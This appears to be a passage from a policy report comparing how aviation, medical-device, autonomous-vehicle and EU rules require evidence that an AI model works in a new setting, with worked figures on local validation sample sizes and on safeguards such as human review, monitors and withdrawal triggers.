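The firmest limit in EASA's guidance is based on how serious a failure could be. Aviation software has an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under the 2024 paper, EASA will at first accept no learned component at level A or B, however good its test results. It says it will revisit this limit with experience.

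The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on its existing rules, under which a system must perform its intended function and its failures must not create an unacceptable hazard. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adds that the developer of a fixed model must consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle the change through the same in-service safety programme it uses for any other aircraft system, but this works only if someone notices the change.

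The FAA doubts that one guideline could define the evidence for every use of AI, so it writes issue papers for individual projects. This lets it match the required evidence to each project, but applicants can't look up in advance what evidence will be enough.

FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a set of slides on air traffic management, comes closer to the problem of transfer. It outlines a tentative certification process with a separate path for AI that is already approved in one system and that an applicant wants to use in another. The applicant assesses what has changed since the earlier use, keeps the documents that still apply and supplies new ones where needed. According to the slides, the criteria for reusing AI may have to differ from those for ordinary software.

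Risk scores from 1 to 10, which the assessor averages within each category, partly determine how strict the process is. Averaging is a poor choice for a new environment because one serious mismatch may be enough to make the model fail, but a score of 10 averaged with two scores of 1 gives only 4.

Both agencies look to industry for a detailed standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on this standard, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that same month, still lists the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of December 31, 2026.

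The first issue of the standard will cover only models trained on labelled data and fixed before use. For aircraft, it goes no higher than level C, in line with EASA. For air traffic systems, which use other scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper accepts, so EASA could reject an applicant who had followed the standard in full.

### Medical devices at new hospitals

American rules for medical AI deal mainly with changes to the device. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

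The changes may be the same everywhere or differ between sites. A manufacturer could therefore use a plan to adjust an alarm threshold at each hospital, as long as every adjustment passed the tests in the protocol. The manufacturer proposes the pass mark and the FDA reviews it.

None of this applies when a hospital adopts the model unchanged. Once the FDA has cleared a device for an intended use, other hospitals can generally buy it for that use without a new submission. The evidence about their patients is whatever the manufacturer submitted for the original clearance. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended validation data that represent the intended patients, with results for relevant subgroups. Such data can establish a device's average performance across the hospitals that supplied them, but an average hides differences between hospitals, such as those in the second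 sepsis model's performance across the four health systems.

British regulators have recently paid more attention to where devices are used. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators test real devices together. The programme's June 2026 report draws on seven case studies. According to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*, the report finds that controlled testing alone does not adequately represent real-world performance. It recommends that manufacturers design validation studies around the assumptions about users, data quality and clinical context that may fail in practice.

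The report also concludes that regulators cannot judge a change by its type alone and need to consider other factors, including the deployment environment. On that view, moving an unchanged model to a different kind of hospital could matter more than updating its software. The report is not formal guidance, but the programme has funding until 2029 to turn such findings into guidance.

In September 2026, the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new system would start under supervision and tight controls, receive fuller authorisation later, and be monitored throughout its life. This resembles confidence bootstrapping, in which a short safe record justifies a somewhat longer period of use.

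Much depends on what a stage covers. If a system passes its supervised stage at three large teaching hospitals and is then authorised nationwide, small hospitals get a model that nobody has tested on their patients. Repeating a short supervised stage at each new kind of hospital would avoid this.

### The case for testing at every hospital

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test afterwards. External validation tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed, but success at one outside hospital doesn't establish that the model will work at the next. The sepsis results support testing before use, and the drift in EuroSCORE's predictions supports repeating the test.

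The main objection is the number of labelled cases needed. If each test took 179, as in the earlier example with a 10% error limit, five hundred hospitals would need 89,500 in total for each round of testing.

Small hospitals also have difficulty testing models on rare conditions. It can take about 96 patients with sepsis to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of sepsis cases a model catches. If 2% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital would need about 4,800 admissions to find that many patients. A large hospital might have that many admissions in a few weeks or months, but one with 1,000 a year would need almost five years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed.

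The cost depends on where the labels come from. Hospitals already record deaths and many later diagnoses, so a model that predicts these can run silently while the outcomes accumulate. Labels that require two specialists to reread each scan are far more expensive. Small hospitals could pool their cases, but they would then have to justify assuming that the model performs similarly in all of them.

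The objection is a good reason to make local tests smaller where errors do little harm, but a weaker reason to omit them, because even a test too small to support a certificate can expose a gross failure.

### Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, was already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco when it applied to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's vehicles may use public roads without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

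Under the state's vehicle rules at that time, a manufacturer had to specify the operational design domain and certify that its vehicles could not drive themselves outside it. It also had to submit test data from that domain, including the miles driven and any collisions, and certify that, based on its own tests, it was satisfied the vehicles were safe. The Public Utilities Commission required a passenger safety plan. The commission approved the expansion to Los Angeles and part of the San Francisco Peninsula on March 1, 2024, despite objections from local governments.

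Waymo introduced its Los Angeles service gradually. It announced the plan in October 2022 and tested driverless cars there in 2023. That October it began offering temporary public rides in one neighbourhood after another. It opened regular service to invited riders in March 2024 and to everyone that November.

The operator therefore collected evidence in the new city, but the rules set no minimum number of local miles and no maximum crash rate. The operator made the main safety judgement itself and supported it with data that the state could examine. Local driving can reveal frequent problems, such as trouble with an unfamiliar type of junction, but it reveals almost nothing about deaths because they are too rare.

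### The setting of use in EU law

The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly than the other rules. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. The data must also take into account, as far as that purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. High-risk systems include safety components in managing road traffic. A model that helped to set speed limits on a German motorway could be high-risk, and if so, a developer with only Californian data would have to explain how those data take German traffic into account.

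Article 42 gives developers a reason to collect local data, because a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to meet this part of Article 10. The Act doesn't specify how much local data is enough or how similar two settings must be. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions, but it gives no figure.

These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as traffic management, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Aviation will follow separate rules, which EASA is writing.

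### Who sets the pass mark

None of these rules sets an error limit for a model in a new environment or a number of labelled cases that would be enough.

| Rule | What the applicant must show | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, 2024 | Data represent the declared domain | Experts, case by case |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Developer considered the full range of conditions | FAA and applicant, for each project |
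| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Model meets the system's performance and data requirements | Developer and authority, for each system |
| FDA change plans | Each change passes its planned tests | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews |
| EU AI Act | Data take the setting of use into account | Developer at first, then whoever assesses the system |
| California, 2024 | Tests took place in the declared domain | Operator certifies, state reviews |

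The OECD's guidance on toxicity models leaves developers to draw the boundary of a model's domain. Where regulators do set numerical limits, they set them on other quantities, such as the rate of catastrophic failures in aircraft.

This flexibility is reasonable. An error that is harmless in a maintenance planner could be fatal in a landing system, so no single percentage would suit both. But that doesn't justify letting applicants leave the percentage unstated. A regulator could require every applicant to fix an error limit, a confidence level and a sampling plan before the test, and still let these differ between systems. Without such a requirement, two applicants can both call their data representative and mean very different things.

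### Safeguards when evidence is thin

Regulators and operators often allow a system into service before the evidence is complete and rely on safeguards to limit harm, though each safeguard misses certain failures.

The simplest approach is to restrict where and when the model may be used. An agency could allow a traffic model only in dry weather and on roads with few trucks. Engineers preparing for certification have to establish the model's limits and find the situations in which its confidence falls, and these can become the restrictions. Restrictions protect only against conditions that somebody has thought of. They also require the system or its user to recognise when a limit has been crossed, which is difficult with gradual changes such as thickening fog.

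Human reviewers can catch errors that they can see. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 1% of cases stay wrong. If the reviewer comes to trust the model and catches only 40%, that share triples to 3%, though the model hasn't changed. The AI Airlock report describes users checking a system less closely in this way as it proves reliable. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Reviewing only cases where the model is unsure would miss its confident mistakes, which can be common after a conditional shift.

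ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes a system in which a monitor checks a complex function and switches to a simpler, more predictable backup if the function exceeds set bounds. The protection depends on the main function and the backup failing for different reasons. If each fails independently once in 1,000 flights, both fail together once in a million. But if 1% of the main function's failures come from a sensor that the backup also uses, joint failures become about eleven times as common. Moving to a new environment makes shared failures more likely, because both may contain assumptions from the old one. For example, an older traffic formula fitted to Californian drivers is a poor backup in Tennessee.

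Input monitoring compares incoming data with the design domain and raises an alarm when they fall outside it. EASA's guidance requires it for the part of a system that contains the model. It needs no labels, so it can work from the first day, but it would raise no alarm if trucks changed the meaning of an ordinary occupancy reading. Staff may also stop looking at the alarms if too many are false. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 readings a day produces 100 false alarms daily.

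A withdrawal trigger is a result, specified in advance, that will end or suspend use of the system. EASA's proposed rules would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. Choosing the trigger before deployment matters because an operator who depends on a system will find reasons to keep it. However, a trigger based on errors needs labels, and it responds slowly when samples are small, as the low detection rate of the request-routing monitor showed.

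Suppose a hospital checks 20 random cases a month and suspends the model if it finds four or more errors. If the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the hospital has a 35% chance of suspending the model each month, so the faulty model stays in use for almost three months on average. Lowering the trigger to three errors raises the monthly chance to about 60%. It also raises the chance of suspending a model within a year when its error rate is still 5%, from about 17% to about 60%.
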